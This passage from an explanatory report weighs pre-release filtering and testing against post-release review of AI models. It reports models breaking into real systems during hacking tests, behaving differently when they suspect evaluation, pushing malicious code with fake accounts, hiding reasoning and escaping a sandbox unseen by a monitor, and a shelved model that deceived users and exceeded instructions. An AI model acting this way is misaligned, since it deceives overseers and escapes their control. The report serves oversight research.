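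Data filtering may therefore barely reduce the number of times people view harmful outputs. If biological weapons account for one in 100 of the harmful outputs in the first example, a perfect filter for that subject would reduce 1,600 views to 1,584. The case for using it depends on how much more harm those 16 views could do than the others.

The result also may not carry over fully to the strongest models. The models in the study were small, handled only text and had much less training than competing models of their size. The tests could not rule out that a more capable model would work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

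### Comparing the two approaches

| | Filtering before release | Review after release |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harms | Misses what staff did not think to exclude or test for | Can find them in real use, if somebody recognises them |
| Speed | Protects the first user, but a new data filter needs a new training run | Takes hours to months, during which the harm continues |
| Reversibility | Developers must retrain the model or supply documents to restore missing knowledge | Staff can lift a ban or restore a post |
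| Errors against honest users | A less useful model | A lost post or account, or a visit from the police |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly the developer, and users who lose useful abilities | People exposed to the harm, reviewers and volunteers |
| Open-weight models | Data filtering still works after download | The developer sees nothing, but platforms can remove posts |

The clearest advantage of review after release is that staff can search old records for harms that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from the company's own test records. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems because a faulty set-up had given the models internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for the testing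 organisation METR, staff found some that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company could search again because it had kept the records. Doing the same with customers' chats would mean storing private conversations for months in case a new question arose. Even with these records, nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months.

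A limited release can reveal common faults before most people encounter them, but it is likely to miss rare ones. In the first example, only 20 outputs in a million are harmful and get past the runtime filter. A trial with 10,000 outputs would have about an 82% chance of containing none. The provider would need a much larger trial, or tests designed to provoke the fault.

How quickly a provider can fix a problem depends on what it has to change. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a developer that discovers a gap in its data filter has to train a new model or rely on weaker measures until it does. Filtering took O'Brien and colleagues only a day and a half, but they still had to train the model afterwards.

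Mistakes are also easier to reverse after release, at least for the provider. OpenAI can restore an account within minutes of deciding that a ban was wrong, but a vaccine researcher has no comparable remedy when some virology was left out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for models that a company runs itself. The company could give trusted users a database of the missing documents, since filtered models can still use information in a prompt. It would then have to decide whom to trust, and a student without a university account might struggle to prove a legitimate purpose.

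Mistaken penalties harm the individual more than missing knowledge does, and correcting them may take an appeal or a court case. But they are easier to notice, because a banned customer knows what happened and may appeal, which gives outsiders some evidence of the error rate. When a data filter removes a harmless paper, no user finds out, and the only sign may be a slightly worse answer years later. The strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed about one document in 12, and the classifier would probably have cleared many of them. Standard tests of general knowledge may be too coarse to detect such losses.

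The filter placement study found that runtime filters also trade usefulness for safety, so a provider faces this choice whether it puts all its safeguards before release or all of them after.

Filtering before release and review after it also burden different people. Before release, a developer pays for testing and filtering, and loses revenue if it delays a model. After release, much of the burden falls on people outside the company. In the example, the 1,600 harmful views come from people who may never have used the chatbot. Wikipedia's volunteers have to check articles, and police officers have to follow up referrals. A company that pays for prevention but not for these consequences has a reason to release too early and leave the remaining problems to review. Lawsuits and fines can make the company pay for some of the harm, though usually long after it occurs.

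With an open-weight model, what the developer does before release matters much more relative to review afterwards. Suppose people run the model from the first example on their own machines, without a runtime filter, and platforms still remove half of the harmful posts they share. Harmful views rise from 1,600 to 8,000. If someone also retrains the model to stop refusing and b falls to zero, harmful views reach 80,000. Data filtering is the part of b that is hardest to remove, but it can't stop someone from adding new material, as the creator of GPT-4chan did.

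### When a model suspects a test

One argument for relying more on review after release is that pre-release tests may be losing their value. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

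A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on its answer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In these audits, an investigator with access to the model's internal workings looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice, and a judge scored the evidence. The score reached Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

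Both matter for interpreting a test. If w is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, then

measured rate of bad behaviour = w × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − w) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose the model suspects a test in 90% of test runs (w = 90%), and misbehaves in 0.1% of those runs and 2% of the others. The test then measures a misbehavior rate of 0.29%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the true rate there is 2%, about seven times as high. If the two rates were reversed, the test would measure 1.81%, about 18 times the true rate of 0.1%. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't affect the measured rate, even when w is 100%.

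*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A belief that nobody real is involved can evidently accompany worse behaviour. But it doesn't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

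Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could do the same thing to a customer. A failed test is therefore still a good reason to worry, although passed tests have become harder to trust.

The same incident shows that a passed test can be hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether they did so because they were better trained or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

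### Later review is getting harder too

Shifting effort from testing before release to review afterwards is harder because later review is also becoming more difficult. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. Providers often use a second model to check an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such checks as necessary because developers can't guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

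Models now need to write down less of their thinking. According to ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models hide their reasoning in normal use.

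In another AISI experiment, models had to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

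These results are more worrying for the review of agents that handle files, email or code than for the review of forum posts and chat answers. A reviewer can recognise a threat or an invented accusation from the words alone, but an agent's harmful action may look like routine work unless the reviewer can see its purpose in the agent's reasoning.

Providers can also use later review to check how misleading their tests are. A provider could use tests to predict how often a fault will occur, then measure its rate in a random sample of real use. If the tests predicted 0.29% and the sample showed 2%, the provider would know how far its tests had underestimated the rate. This would require permission to examine private conversations, a fault that reviewers can recognise and, if the fault is rare, a large sample. Models may also infer that they are being monitored in real use. According to ifeng,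 OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, defines oversight as audits before release, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents. A weakness in one can damage the others. For example, if a model leaves little written reasoning, testers and investigators both have less to read.

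### The release that OpenAI cancelled

The best recent evidence that internal tests can still stop a bad model is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

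OpenAI gave up a valuable model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. The ability to work alone makes the reported faults more dangerous, because a user who isn't supervising an agent is less likely to notice when it exceeds its instructions.

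Review after release would probably have been a poor substitute for holding this model back. People who believe a false account of what an agent has done won't report it, so d would have been low. Once the agent has sent a message or deleted a file, finding the fault doesn't undo the action. Some users would eventually have noticed, and OpenAI could then have withdrawn the model, but only after others had relied on it.

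The decision also contrasts with the GPT-4o release of April 2025, when OpenAI went ahead despite some expert testers' doubts. The contrast suggests the company has become more willing to act on bad results, although one decision after one set of tests can't establish a lasting change. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it still had a new model to sell.

A cancelled release doesn't show how many faults the tests miss. Like a correct flag from a scanning system, it is evidence that the tests can catch something, but it doesn't measure their recall. If GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved openly enough for testers to notice, a model whose similar tendencies didn't show during testing might have passed. Outsiders could learn more if OpenAI recorded its test predictions for each model it releases, then published how they compared with the faults it found in the following months.
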